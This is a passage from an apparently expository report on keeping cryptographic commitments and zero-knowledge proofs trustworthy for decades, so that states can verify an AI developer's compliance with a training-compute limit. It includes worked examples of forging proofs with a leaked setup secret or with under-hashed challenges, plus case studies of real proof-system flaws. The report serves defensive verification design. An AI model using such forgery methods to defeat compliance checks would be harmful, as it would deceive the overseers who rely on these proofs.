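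| Use a switchable commitment | At t0 for the design, and before the first opening after the break for the switch | Statistical binding or a hash function, depending on the design |
| Open the log to an escrow | Before the old binding fails | The holders of the escrow |

*Long-Term Secure Commitments via Extractable-Binding Commitments* (Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann, 2017) shows how to renew a commitment without opening it. The developer uses a different scheme to make a new commitment to both the original content and the original opening. The following example uses the small numbers from above.

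1. In January 2027 the developer sends the commitment 9, which it can open with (3, 5).
2. In 2031 doubts arise about discrete logarithms, and the developer sends a second commitment, under a new scheme, to the pair (3, 5).
3. In 2033 somebody finds the exponent 7.
4. In 2036 the developer opens the second commitment. State B reads (3, 5) and checks that 2^3 × 13^5 gives 9.

To claim 8 crashes in 2036, the developer would need the second commitment to contain (8, 9). It could have put that pair there only if it already knew the exponent in 2031. The first scheme therefore has to be binding only until 2031, and the second from then on. If the second scheme becomes doubtful too, the developer makes a third commitment that also contains the opening of the second.

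This reasoning is intuitive but hard to turn into a proof. The usual definition of binding says that nobody can produce two openings of one commitment. A developer who cheats in 2036 reveals the false opening only then, so no break of the first scheme is visible before 2031. Buldas and colleagues therefore require *extractable* binding. Whoever makes a commitment must already know its content, in the sense that a program with full access to their computation could extract it immediately. A false opening in 2036 would then imply that the developer already knew it in 2031. Hash functions need stronger assumptions than ordinary collision resistance to provide this property.

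The risk grows slowly with repeated renewals. Geihs considers a committer who renews once a year, with up to five new schemes becoming available each year and a basic risk of 2^−192 for each scheme. The formula in the thesis gives an upper bound on the chance of successful cheating of about 2^−181 after ten years and 2^−175 after a hundred.

With this method, State B learns whether the renewal was honest only when the developer opens the log. For Pedersen commitments, *How to Securely Prolong the Computational Bindingness of Pedersen Commitments* (Demirel and Lancrenon, 2015) gives a method that lets the verifier check immediately. The developer makes a new commitment in a larger group and proves in perfect zero-knowledge that it contains the same value as the old one. Older proofs of equality don't work here because two numbers can be the same message in one group and different messages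 in the other. For example, 3 and 14 are the same message when exponents are taken modulo 11, but different messages in a larger group. State B must receive the new proof before the old commitment stops being binding, because afterwards the developer could prove that the old commitment matches a new one to any value.

### Renewing the timestamps

A renewal protects State B only if State B can be sure when the developer made it. State B can rely on its own records, but a third country would need a timestamp, which is typically a timestamp service's signature on the commitment and the date. Signature schemes also age, so before an old scheme's signatures can be forged, a service using a newer scheme has to sign the commitment, the old timestamp and the current date. In Geihs's design, timestamp renewals follow a separate schedule from commitment renewals, and the timestamp services never see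 the log.

Geihs and Buchmann tested their storage system, ELSA, in a scenario with 12,000 records of 10 kilobytes each over 100 years. ELSA covers the whole collection with one commitment and one timestamp. Renewing the timestamps took 0.34 seconds, compared with almost 22 minutes for an earlier system that stamped each record separately. After 100 years, ELSA's commitments and timestamps took up about 17 megabytes, compared with 1.75 gigabytes for the earlier system.

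Renewing the commitment to a petabyte log is more work, because the developer has to read all the data again. At one gigabyte per second, a single processor core would need about 12 days to hash it, but a thousand cores could finish in 17 minutes. This costs very little compared with the training run, so expense is a poor reason to delay renewal. State B should set the schedule, because it loses if the binding fails.

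Renewal helps only if someone notices that a scheme is weakening in time for the developer to leave it. If each new scheme is as likely as the last to fail without warning, renewing every year does not improve the chance of getting through ten years, because the log always depends on the latest scheme. There was plenty of warning about the hash function SHA-1. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* reports that the US standards institute NIST began phasing it out for signatures in 2011, and the first public collision came in 2017. But the article also notes that SIKE, a leading candidate for post-quantum encryption, had been studied for years before an attack that ran on ordinary computers broke it in 2022. To guard against such a surprise, State B needs the developer to have committed to the log under two assumptions from the start.

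### Commitments with a built-in switch

Ordinary renewal doesn't work well when thousands of strangers own the commitments, because some will miss the deadline. Ruffing and Malavolta designed their switch commitments for this situation, since a cryptocurrency cannot replace the commitments already on its ledger. But the extra value in each ElGamal commitment makes its hiding only computational, so the developer would not want this version for its log.

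A later variant keeps the extra value secret until the switch. The post *switch commitments (again)*, on the mailing list of the payment system Mimblewimble, credits the idea to Pieter Wuille. The committer first computes an ElGamal pair (A, B) for the message and then publishes only

com = A · h^Hash(A, B).

This looks and works like an ordinary Pedersen commitment. After the switch, the committer also reveals A and B, and verifiers check the formula. Knowing the exponent that connects g and h is no longer enough to cheat, because changing A or B also changes the hash. The developer could reveal A and B only for the entries it is about to open, which would keep the others hidden.

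The cryptocurrency Zcash uses a similar approach. Its ledger contains commitments to "notes", which work like banknotes and record, among other things, an amount and a recipient. In *Orchard Quantum Recoverability*, also known as Zcash Improvement Proposal (ZIP) 2005, Hopwood and Grigg (2025) warn that the commitments in two of Zcash's payment pools, Sapling and Orchard, are not binding against a quantum computer. Switching to a post-quantum proof system would not fix this, even if Zcash also used a suitable hash function to rebuild the tree that holds the commitments. An attacker could still open old commitments as notes that never existed and spend those notes, because the new proof system would only confirm that the attacker knows a valid opening.

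Their remedy is for the wallet to compute the randomness by hashing a secret seed together with all the fields of the note, so that it is no longer independent of the amount and the recipient. If Zcash ever has to shut down its present protocol, owners could recover their money by proving that they know both the note and the seed. In the example modulo 23, suppose the developer had to use r = Hash(seed, m). In 2033 the developer can still calculate that opening 9 as 8 requires r = 9, but must also find a seed for which Hash(seed, 8) = 9. That search would soon succeed with 11 possible values, but not with 2^256.

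A developer could seal its log this way and keep the efficient proofs that Pedersen commitments allow. It should make the seed much longer than r, for example 1,024 bits, so that each possible content of the log is consistent with a huge number of seeds and the commitment still hides the content statistically. State B would have to require the seed in every opening, and in every proof it accepts after the break.

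Zcash's *Quantum Recoverability*, a guide to the new notes, says that they do not make present payments safe against quantum computers and that the recovery protocol's design is unfinished. In a forum thread also called *Quantum Recoverability*, a participant says the change protects balances and the ability to spend, but not privacy. Zcash introduced the notes on 28 July 2026 with a new pool called Ironwood. According to *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, Orchard then held about 3.66 million coins, and by mid-August more than 1.5 million coins had entered Ironwood, not all of them from Orchard. Owners have to move their money themselves, and they will lose access to anything left in the older pools when Zcash disables those pools. The developer's log, by contrast, has only one owner, so State B could demand that the developer renew it.

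### Opening early to an escrow

The developer can also open the whole log before the break to an escrow holder State B trusts. The escrow holder checks the log against the commitment while it is still binding, keeps a copy, and answers State B's questions until 2037. State B then no longer depends on any commitment, but the developer must rely on the escrow holder to keep its secrets until 2057.

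Secret sharing reduces this risk. In ELSA, several holders each store a share of the data and of the random strings needed to open the commitments. A group of holders smaller than a set threshold learns nothing, even with unlimited computing power. The holders periodically exchange messages to refresh all the shares, so a thief cannot combine a share stolen this year with one stolen five years later. For the training log, State A and State B could each appoint two holders and agree on a neutral fifth, and any three of the five could reconstruct the log. Neither state's two appointees could then open the log alone or block an opening that the other three holders supported.

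The holders must also check that the developer gave them genuine shares. Pedersen's verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check its own share against public commitments, but the developer must also show that these commitments contain the same log as the original one, and must do so before it can break any of them. Each holder should then keep its own dated record of the result, because a developer that later breaks the commitments could produce different shares that also pass the check.

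## Old proofs shown to new verifiers

Suppose State C joins the agreement in 2037 and asks whether the developer kept to the limit ten years earlier. State B still has the proof file from March 2027, and the checking program still accepts it. But somebody broke the assumption behind the proof in 2035, so an undated copy could have been forged since then and is no evidence to State C, even if the claim is true. Unless State C can establish when the proof was made, the proof has to stay sound until State C checks it in 2037, and then until the next newcomer does.

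### Files kept as evidence

A non-interactive proof is useful as evidence because its owner can show it to others. In 2003, Pass pointed out in *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model* that this fits badly with zero-knowledge. A verifier should be able to simulate everything it receives, yet here it receives a proof that it could not have made and can send to others. This is possible because the simulator may choose the public parameters or the hash function's outputs, while a real verifier has to use the same ones as everyone else.

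A break can remove this difference. In the definition that Benarroch and colleagues use, the simulator creates the parameters together with a secret that lets it write proofs without the prover's data. Someone who computes the secret behind the real parameters can do the same. If the system is perfectly zero-knowledge, these proofs have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, so no expert can tell them apart by examining them. *Quantum Disruption* (2025) explains that a quantum computer would destroy the soundness of zkSNARKs based on pairings (a special operation on certain elliptic curves), but that their zero-knowledge would often survive because it is statistical or perfect. That zero-knowledge would protect the developer's secrets until 2057 but also make forgeries undetectable.

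The proof that Babbush and colleagues published about their quantum circuits has this weakness. Its final layer uses Groth16, a pairing-based system, and a machine like the one they describe could probably break the curve behind it. Once one exists, anyone could write a proof claiming a circuit of any size. To trust the proof in 2040, a reader would need to know that the file was already public in 2026. But Babbush and colleagues also committed to the circuits with SHA-256 hashes, which should stay binding, so they could publish the circuits and let the reader check them directly.

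*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a proposal for zero-knowledge audits of AI systems, asks the designer of each audit to write down which properties the chosen proof system lacks and why that is acceptable. Pairing-based proofs are smaller and quicker to check but lack post-quantum security. That may be acceptable if an auditor checks the proof this year and never needs it again. If a court may want the proof in 2040, the designer should also write down how the court will learn when it was made.

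### Records of live exchanges

If the developer had answered State B's challenges live, the record would not convince State C even if the cryptography remained unbroken, because State B could have simulated the exchange. State A and State B could also have staged it together. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University explain that an observer must allow for the possibility that the prover knew the coin tosses in advance, but that publicly recorded coin tosses would make the record convincing.

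Two states that want lasting evidence can have the developer publish its locked boxes and take the challenges from the next day's public lottery draw. State C must then know that the boxes came before the draw, because anyone who has seen the draw can prepare boxes to match it without breaking any assumption.

A sealed device can also turn a live exchange into evidence. *On Tamper-Resistance from a Theoretical Viewpoint* (Mateus and Vaudenay, 2009) describes tamper-proof hardware that runs a single program and displays a fingerprint of that program beside every result. State B loads the verifier's program into the device and passes messages between it and the developer. Afterwards the display shows that an honest verifier accepted. The paper presents this as an attack on provers who expect to leave no evidence, but rival states could agree to it openly. State C would have to trust the manufacturer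 and believe that nobody had tampered with the device in ten years. The device would also need a reliable clock, because without one State C could not tell whether it had accepted a genuine proof in 2027 or a forged one in 2036.

### Proofs that verify earlier proofs

Some systems chain proofs together. Each proof covers one stretch of work and also shows that the previous proof passes the check, so a newcomer only has to check the last one. Suppose the developer updates its model every January from 2027 to 2036, and each time adds a proof that the total computation is still under the limit. State B checks every proof as it arrives, while State C checks only the 2036 proof but still relies on all ten.

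Using a post-quantum system for new links does not repair the chain after a break. If the developer switches in 2036, the new link proves that its maker has an old-style proof for the years up to 2035 that passes the old check. By then a cheat can make such a proof for an invented history, so what the new link proves is true but doesn't show that the history is real. As *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* explains, putting one check inside another proof does not restore binding once somebody can compute alternative openings.

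If the developer had switched in January 2034, the new link would have been good evidence for the earlier years, because nobody could yet forge an old-style proof. State C would still need to know that this link dates from 2034 and that the later links continue from it. The chain saves work only if the switch comes before the break, in which case the parties have to secure the date of one link instead of eight.

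### Leaked setup secrets

Some proof systems need a setup in which somebody picks a secret number τ, publishes values computed from it, and deletes τ. Cryptographers call τ *toxic waste*, because anyone who keeps it can forge proofs of false claims. KZG, a commitment scheme used in many zkSNARKs, needs this kind of setup.

The prover encodes its data as a polynomial p and commits to it by sending g^p(τ), which it can compute from the published values g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on. To show that p(z) = v, it sends W = g^w, where

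w = (p(τ) − v)/(τ − z).

If v is the right value, X − z divides p(X) − v, so the prover can compute W from the published values without knowing τ. The verifier uses a pairing to check that w·(τ − z) = p(τ) − v without learning any of the exponents.

The powers of 2 modulo 23 illustrate the arithmetic, although this small group has no pairing. Exponents again count modulo 11. Let τ = 7 and p(X) = X + 3, so the commitment is 2^10 = 12. For the true claim p(1) = 4, the division (X + 3 − 4)/(X − 1) gives 1, so W = 2 whatever τ is. For the false claim p(1) = 5, the division leaves a remainder, and the published values don't help compute W. But someone who knows that τ = 7 can compute w = (10 − 5)/(7 − 1) = 5/6, which is 10 modulo 11, and send W = 2^10 = 12. The check succeeds because 10 × 6 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11.

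Many people can contribute to τ to prevent leaks. *zQR* (2026), a design for checking proofs on phones, notes that the setup is then sound as long as at least one contributor is honest. But deleting τ does not protect against a break, because the published values determine τ, and the on-setup attack described earlier would recover it.

If τ leaks in 2032, what State B learned in March 2027 does not change. But State B has to stop accepting new proofs under the same parameters, and State C can no longer rely on an undated file. If the leak stays secret, neither state knows when the parameters became unsafe.

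### Forward forgery and loss of trust

In a June 2026 study, the Swiss cryptologist Andreas Renz distinguished two consequences of a break in a proof system. *Forward forgery* means that a verifier still in use accepts new false proofs. *Retroactive trust erosion* means that old proofs lose their value as evidence because nobody can distinguish them from forgeries. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, an article by Marin Ivezic, argues that this loss of trust is limited on a working blockchain, because the order of the blocks shows that the network accepted a proof before the break. It does the most damage to files kept without such a record.

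Forward forgery is hardest to stop when nobody can replace the verifier. Ivezic notes in *Trust Now, Forge Later (TNFL)* that industrial equipment often stays in service for 15 to 30 years, with its cryptography built into hardware or firmware. An AI agreement could create the same problem. Suppose AI chips made in 2027 can join a large cluster only after checking a proof that the planned run is under the limit, and the checking program is fixed in the silicon. If the chips stay in use until 2042 and the proof system is broken in 2035, their owners can use forged proofs to start forbidden runs for seven years. For equipment that cannot change, Ivezic suggests adding a gateway with newer cryptography that checks commands first. That may protect a factory from outsiders, but a chip owner who wants to exceed the limit would try to bypass the gateway, so State B would need some control over it.

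Renz calls the threat *collect now, forge later*, by analogy with harvest now, decrypt later. Ivezic prefers *trust now, forge later*, because the keys and checking programs are usually public, so the attacker has nothing to collect in secret. Ivezic's name fits forward forgery better, since the forger needs only public parameters and a verifier that still trusts them. Neither name fits State C, which trusted nothing in 2027 and has no evidence of a date in 2037. Ivezic also warns that forgers could rewrite historical records, but they could do this only where nobody else holds a dated copy.

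### A dated acceptance record

In March 2027 State A, State B and a neutral state can sign a short statement giving the hash of the proof file, the exact claim, the version of the checking program, its parameters and the date. In 2037 State C can compare the hash with the file and run the check again, so it relies on the signers only for the date. If the proof had been a live exchange, State C could not repeat it, and the signers would also have to confirm the result. Including the exact claim stops the developer from presenting a genuine proof about one run as if it were about another.

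The signers should have opposing interests. State A alone could backdate a proof for its own developer, and State B alone could deny having received one. The neutral party's signature matters if State C suspects that A and B have made a private deal. If all three signers use elliptic-curve signatures, anyone with a quantum computer could forge the record too, so they need hash-based signatures or renewed timestamps. They could also have newspapers in several countries print the hash, since the printed copies would be very hard to change nine years later.

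This record would help State C but would do nothing about old chips that still accept forged proofs.

### A closing date for old formats

The parties can prevent forward forgery by agreeing that their verifiers will refuse old-format proofs from, say, January 2031. Renz estimates that replacing a proof system takes three to five years, including audits and coordinated deployment. To finish before a break in January 2035, the parties would have to start between January 2030 and January 2032. Since nobody knows when the break will come, an earlier start is safer.

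Verifiers can accept both formats during the changeover. Ivezic wants the parties to publish the end date and warns that accepting both is safe only before the break, because a verifier that still does so afterwards will accept forgeries. Somebody also has to enforce the date. Software went on supporting the hash function SHA-1 for years after the official deadline, until browser makers, who were few enough to coordinate, began to reject certificates that used it. State B can likewise refuse old formats in its own checks, but it cannot enforce that refusal on chips in State A's data centres.

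A blanket refusal would also reject the genuine proof of March 2027. The agreement should therefore make an exception for old proofs with a record that they existed before the closing date. *Post Quantum Recovery Of Hashed Addresses With No Confiscatory Risk* (2026) lists a similar idea for Bitcoin. Before a deadline, owners would use their old keys to approve a quantum-safe way of spending their coins and get the approval timestamped. They could still use that approval after the network restricted spending with old keys.

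### Proving the old statement again

The developer can also use a post-quantum proof system to give State C a new proof that the log sealed in January 2027 describes a run under 10^24 FLOP. State C then doesn't need the old proof, and it can ask for proofs about matters that nobody raised in 2027.

This works only if the developer still has the log and its random strings, and the commitment is still binding. The developer in the running case has to keep the log and strings until 2037, so State C has arrived just in time. The new proof is as useful as the original if the developer used a hash commitment that is still secure. With an ordinary Pedersen commitment, the developer would have had to make the new proof before the commitment stopped being binding.

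State C also needs to know that the commitment dates from January 2027. Otherwise the developer could commit to an invented log in 2036 and give a sound proof about it. So a fresh proof still depends on a dated record, but only of the short commitment.

The amount of computation may be another obstacle. The Zcash project expects more computationally demanding proofs to be practical for recovering old funds, but each of those proofs covers a single payment note. The developer would have to prove a claim about an entire training run again.

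### Who has to prove the date

Either side may rely on a file whose age is disputed. The developer may defend itself with a proof dated 2027, and State B may say the proof was made last month. Or State B may present an old proof that contradicts newly opened parts of the log, and State A may say somebody forged it after the break.

Suppose a tribunal starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the run stayed under the limit. An undated proof shown after the break leaves the odds at 4 to 1. Now suppose the proof comes with a signed acceptance record. If a cheat had a 2 percent chance of getting a false date into the record and a 2 percent chance of being able to forge the proof by March 2027, a false claim would come with such evidence at most about 4 percent of the time. The odds rise by a factor of at least 25, to at least 100 to 1.

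When an undated file is the only evidence, whoever bears the burden of proof will lose, so the agreement should settle in advance who that is. If an allegation of forgery alone were enough to set aside an old proof, State A could disown anything its developer had claimed, but if undated files counted as genuine, State A could forge a clean record after the break.

Ivezic recommends choosing between two policies before any migration. A proof can count if it was valid under the verifier in use at the time, or only if it remains valid under the current one. Under the first policy, whether a proof counts depends on its date. The second forces the developer to keep re-proving old claims, and an honest developer that has lost its log would fail.

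In the running case, it is fairer to judge a proof by the verifier in use at the time, and the burden of proof should depend on the records. If a signed acceptance record exists, anyone who disputes the proof should have to give specific evidence, such as signs that the setup secret had leaked before March 2027. Without such a record, the party that presents the file, whether accusing or defending, should have to establish the file's date. Until the end of 2037, State B can also demand that the developer produce a new proof or open the log, and a refusal should count against the developer. After that, the developer may have legitimately destroyed the log, so its inability to produce a new proof should not count as evidence of cheating.

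## Flaws that were already there when the proof was checked

In trusting the March 2027 proof, State B assumes that the developer could not forge one at the time. But the developer might have had a secret mathematical method or found an error in the software. Attackers have used both against real systems, and outsiders have sometimes learned of a weakness only years after it appeared.

### Secret cryptanalysis

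In May 2012 security researchers announced that they had discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in the Middle East, most of them in Iran. It spread by posing as a Windows update with a valid Microsoft signature. To get this signature, its makers prepared a harmless-looking certificate and a second one, with the same MD5 hash, that allowed its holder to sign software. A Microsoft licensing service signed the harmless-looking certificate, and because the signature covered only the hash, it was valid for both.

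Marc Stevens, who had helped publish a method for making such pairs, at first assumed Flame's makers had used it. His forensic software showed they had used an unpublished variant. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, Flame's makers apparently carried out the attack in February 2010 and may have begun developing it before June 2009. Outsiders learned of it in 2012.

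The secret variant was no better than the public method, however. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of it from a single forged certificate. They estimate that a collision took about 2^49.3 MD5 computations, or 40,000 hours on one processor core, which is about 27 times the work of the best published method. Cryptographers had known since 2004 that MD5 was unsafe. Microsoft had banned MD5 signatures from January 2009 but overlooked its licensing service. Flame's makers succeeded because of that oversight and could have used the public method instead.

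Other discoveries have stayed secret for longer. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design the DES cipher at IBM, revealed that the team had known about a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis since 1974. IBM kept it secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency, and academic researchers published it only around 1990.

However, attackers seem to use such secrets rarely. Network Computing quoted Matt Blaze, a cryptography researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, who could not think of another case outside espionage and war in which a working attack used unpublished cryptanalysis. Blaze also expected intelligence agencies to be very reluctant to put a new technique into malware, where somebody might find it. But an agency might make an exception to attack an agreement between rival states on AI.

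### Errors in proof systems

Hackett (2019) reports in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* that Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company behind Zcash, noticed a mathematical mistake on 1 March 2018 while preparing a conference talk. The setup of Zcash's original proof system had produced extra values. According to OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), an entry in a database of software flaws, an attacker could use them to turn a proof of one claim into an apparently valid proof of another, and so create money. Zcash's users kept accepting proofs from the flawed system for almost eight months after the discovery. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that only four people knew about the flaw until an upgrade fixed it on 28 October 2018. The public learned of it in February 2019.

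A flaw in Orchard, Zcash's later payment pool, lasted longer. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that it was present from the pool's launch in May 2022 until an emergency fix at the beginning of June 2026. Orchard's proofs include a multiplication on an elliptic curve, and the proof system did not fully check the multiplication's inputs. The organisation Shielded Labs had hired Hornby in April to look for such errors. Hornby found this one on 29 May with the help of Anthropic's model Opus 4.8, released the day before. On a private test network, Hornby's exploit produced unlimited, undetectable counterfeit coins.

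Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone had exploited the flaw earlier, because leading cryptographers had missed it for years, few people had Hornby's skills and tools, and developers fixed it within days. But they advise users not to rely on this judgment. The years of unsuccessful review suggest that the flaw was hard to find, but also that expert review can miss a fatal error.

If each new model helps skilled people find errors that earlier reviewers missed, whoever gets the best models first has a head start. A frontier AI developer can use its own models before releasing them, so it may be unusually good at finding errors in State B's verifier.

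OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes the same mistake in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. All six replace a live verifier's coin tosses with a hash, which has to cover every value that affects the check, but they left some values out. In a simplified example, the verifier checks that a + c·v = b, where v is part of the public claim and c is the challenge. If the hash covers v, changing v also changes c, and a cheat has to start again. If the hash omits v, the cheat can wait until c is fixed and then choose v = (b − a)/c, which always passes. Using errors of this kind, OtterSec's researchers could "prove" that they had a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

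OtterSec reported the errors between September and December 2025, and the developers had fixed all of them by March 2026, each with one or two lines of code. OtterSec partly blames academic papers, which usually analyse a protocol with a live verifier and leave programmers to work out what the hash must cover. Ordinary tests miss the error because they run an honest prover. Thaler's warning that bugs are a bigger risk than quantum computers applied to Jolt, a system built by Thaler's employer, a16z.

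The first known attacks on live zero-knowledge systems came in early 2026 and exploited an even simpler mistake. According to zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, the operators of two systems had skipped the last step of the setup. Well-intentioned hackers took about $1.5 million from one system, and someone took 5 ether from the other.

### Google's proof and its forgery

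Babbush and colleagues published their quantum estimates on 30 March 2026 with a zero-knowledge proof that let others check the numbers without learning how to carry out the attack. The proof covers the most resource-intensive step, which adds two points on the curve. With it, the team claims to have a circuit for this step that uses at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates (the operations that largely determine the running time). A second proof covers a version with more qubits and fewer gates.

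The checking program runs the secret circuit on 9,024 inputs. A hash function derives these inputs from the circuit itself, so the team can't simply pick inputs that work. A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1 percent of inputs would pass with probability at most 0.99^9,024, or about 2^−130. The full attack repeats the step 28 times, and table lookups add about 0.2 million gates each time. The total is (2.7 + 0.2) × 28 ≈ 81 million gates, within the published limit of 90 million.

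To prove that the program had run correctly, the team used SP1, a tool for proving the execution of ordinary programs. SP1's basic proofs rely on hash functions but did not guarantee that the circuit would stay hidden, so the team wrapped them in a Groth16 proof, which is zero-knowledge but relies on elliptic curves. Babbush and colleagues called this a "practical irony" but argued that the proof is still sound because no quantum computer able to forge it exists yet.

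This reasoning is correct about quantum computers. A machine built in 2035 would not change what readers learned in March 2026. They only had to rule out that Google secretly had such a machine already, which was very unlikely given the number of qubits required. If Google did have one, elliptic curves would be in even more danger than the proof suggested.

Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof for a circuit that apparently used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The proof was false, but it passed Google's original verifier. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the circuit really used almost six million Toffoli gates. Because of errors in the checking program, it didn't count these gates and allowed steps that a quantum circuit cannot perform. Some of the errors came from code that skipped safety checks, presumably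 to reduce the computation needed for the proof. Google corrected the program, and Trail of Bits says that the scientific claims are unaffected.

The forgery exploited errors in the checking program, which accepted circuits it should have rejected. The proof correctly showed that the program had accepted a circuit, and the forgery did not exploit any weakness in the cryptography of SP1 or Groth16. SP1 has had errors of its own, including a critical one in version 3 that Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* describes. Anyone who found the checking program's errors could have forged a proof on the day Google published its own, without a quantum computer. Google's proof was therefore weaker evidence than its readers thought, even though the assumption Google had warned about held.

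The forgery revealed nothing about Google's circuits. Google still had them, so it could prove its claim again with the corrected program. If somebody finds an error in State B's checking program in 2030, State B can likewise ask the developer for a new proof, since the developer has to keep the log until 2037 anyway. An honest developer would only have to compute the new proof.

Trail of Bits credits its discovery entirely to Google's decision to publish the checking program with thorough instructions. State B should publish its own program well before March 2027 and invite others to attack it. Secrecy would not stop a dishonest developer from looking for errors, because the developer needs the program to make its proof.

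### Why past cheating may leave no trace

Stevens could recognise the attack behind Flame because the forged certificate still contained the data that produced the collision. Perfectly zero-knowledge proofs need not contain any such trace. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* says there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in Orchard, but because the pool is private, looking inside it can't prove that nobody did.

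State B can recheck its stored copy of an old proof with a corrected verifier if the original verifier failed to check something visible in the proof file. But if the missing check concerned hidden data, as in Orchard and in Google's program, the stored file may look the same whether or not the prover cheated.

The type of hiding also affects what State B can learn later. Suppose the commitment to the log is statistically binding and somebody breaks its hiding in 2045. State B can then read the log and see whether the run exceeded the limit. This exposes the developer's secrets, but also any false entries. If the commitment is statistically hiding, State B can never learn from it whether the developer used a true log or a false one, however powerful computers become.

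If the hiding is computational, a developer who is thinking of cheating has to worry that the record itself may one day expose the fraud. Statistical hiding removes that risk and leaves only inspections, openings and whistleblowers to worry about. Blaze's reason for expecting restraint is also weaker here, because an agency that forges a perfectly zero-knowledge proof need not give the other side an example of its technique.

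### When the prover has better cryptanalysts

If State A's cryptanalysts are far ahead of State B's, State B has little basis for estimating q, the probability that the developer could break the assumption in time. State B may therefore prefer statistical soundness, as Pappu suggested for users facing a powerful prover, and leave the developer to rely on an assumption for secrecy. This makes some sense because the side with better cryptanalysts is better at choosing an assumption that will last. But the assumption would have to last thirty years, and State A can't be sure that nobody else will break it in that time.

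State B would also need live challenges and a statistically binding commitment to the log, so the developer would have to give up everlasting secrecy for the log.

Statistical soundness helps less if the software is unreliable. Let s be the probability that the developer could exploit a software error by March 2027. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at least about 1/(q + s). If q is 2 percent and s is 1 percent, this factor is about 33, and statistical soundness raises it to 100 by removing q. If s is 10 percent, the factor only rises from about 8 to 10. State B should therefore make sure s is small before asking the developer to give up lasting secrecy.

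### Precautions

Live challenges prevent the error that OtterSec found, as long as State B draws each challenge after the claim is fixed. With fresh parameters, a short deadline also rules out slow attacks. The collision attack used for Flame took about 40,000 core-hours, so finishing it in ten minutes would need 240,000 cores, even if the work divided perfectly. Most attackers don't have that many, but a developer with very large data centres might. A deadline would not help against errors like those in Orchard or Google's program, which a cheat can study in advance.

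Two proofs under unrelated assumptions reduce the risk of a secret mathematical break if the developer combines them correctly. To protect against software errors too, the checking programs must be independent. If Google had used a second proof system but the same checking program, the false circuit could have passed both. Even separate teams may make the same mistake, as the six systems in OtterSec's report show. Having one team write a checker from the text of the agreement without seeing the other team's code would help, although the developer would then have to compute two proofs.

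State B can also have its software *formally verified*, which means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets an exact specification. Ironwood, the pool that replaced Orchard, runs a formally verified circuit, according to Zcash (2026). zkSecurity also describes an Ethereum Foundation project that aims for bug-free proof systems of this kind by 2027. This method is well suited to catching errors like Orchard's, because a missing condition would normally make the proof of correctness impossible to complete.

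Formal verification protects only the parts that somebody has verified. Singh (2026), in *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, found three errors in the code that generates challenges for a formally verified circuit. One of them let a prover reuse an old proof with a different public input. The specification can also be wrong. If it omits some type of computation from the count, a program verified against it will always omit it too.

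Spot checks provide evidence that does not depend on the proof system. State B picks random segments of the log, the developer opens them, and State B repeats those parts of the training. If 1 percent of 10,000 segments are false, checking 300 random segments has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. If only one segment is false, the chance is 3 percent. Spot checks are therefore useful mainly against cheating that affects many segments. They also require the commitments to be binding, and each check reveals part of the log.

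Zcash has another safeguard, the *turnstile*, that limits the total damage. According to the investment firm Galaxy, this accounting rule prevents more coins from leaving a private pool than verifiably entered it. Suppose users deposit 100 coins and a forger creates 30 more. If the forger withdraws 30 coins first, the honest owners can withdraw only 70, so they lose 30 even though the total number of coins in circulation stays correct. A user replying to Wilcox and colleagues pointed out that a fast forger could withdraw first.

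The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* reports that Orchard has allowed only withdrawals since the Ironwood upgrade in July 2026. This may eventually reveal counterfeiting, if owners of genuine coins find that they can't withdraw them. But if the owners of 30 genuine coins have lost their keys, a forger could withdraw 30 counterfeit coins without anybody noticing. ZODL presents Ironwood as a way to settle the question of counterfeiting for good. Wilcox claims less in MetaTrader's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*. He says the main purpose is to let users verify the current supply rather than to establish whether anyone counterfeited coins in the past.

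An AI agreement can limit damage in a similar way by counting chips. If a site had 1,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip could perform at most 10^15 operations per second, the site could not have performed more than about 5.2 × 10^24 operations. Even a perfectly forged proof could therefore hide a run of at most about five times the agreed limit at that site. This bound doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption, but State B must count the chips correctly and know about every site used in the run.

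## Choosing assumptions for AI compliance verification

### What current proposals would prove

The right cryptography for an AI agreement depends on what the developer must prove and how long State B may keep asking about it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three claims a treaty body might want to check: that training stayed under a compute threshold, that it did not use a prohibited dataset, and that a safety evaluation gave a particular result. State B may also want to know that the model a company runs today is the one it evaluated.

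*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes a design for the first two claims. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers its dataset, initial weights, a private description of the training procedure and the limits it promises to keep. During the run, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while devices on the network cables record hashes of the traffic between machines. The auditor then picks random steps, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that those steps followed the procedure covered by the first hash. Each proof also adds to a running total of operations and shows that the total is still under the limit.

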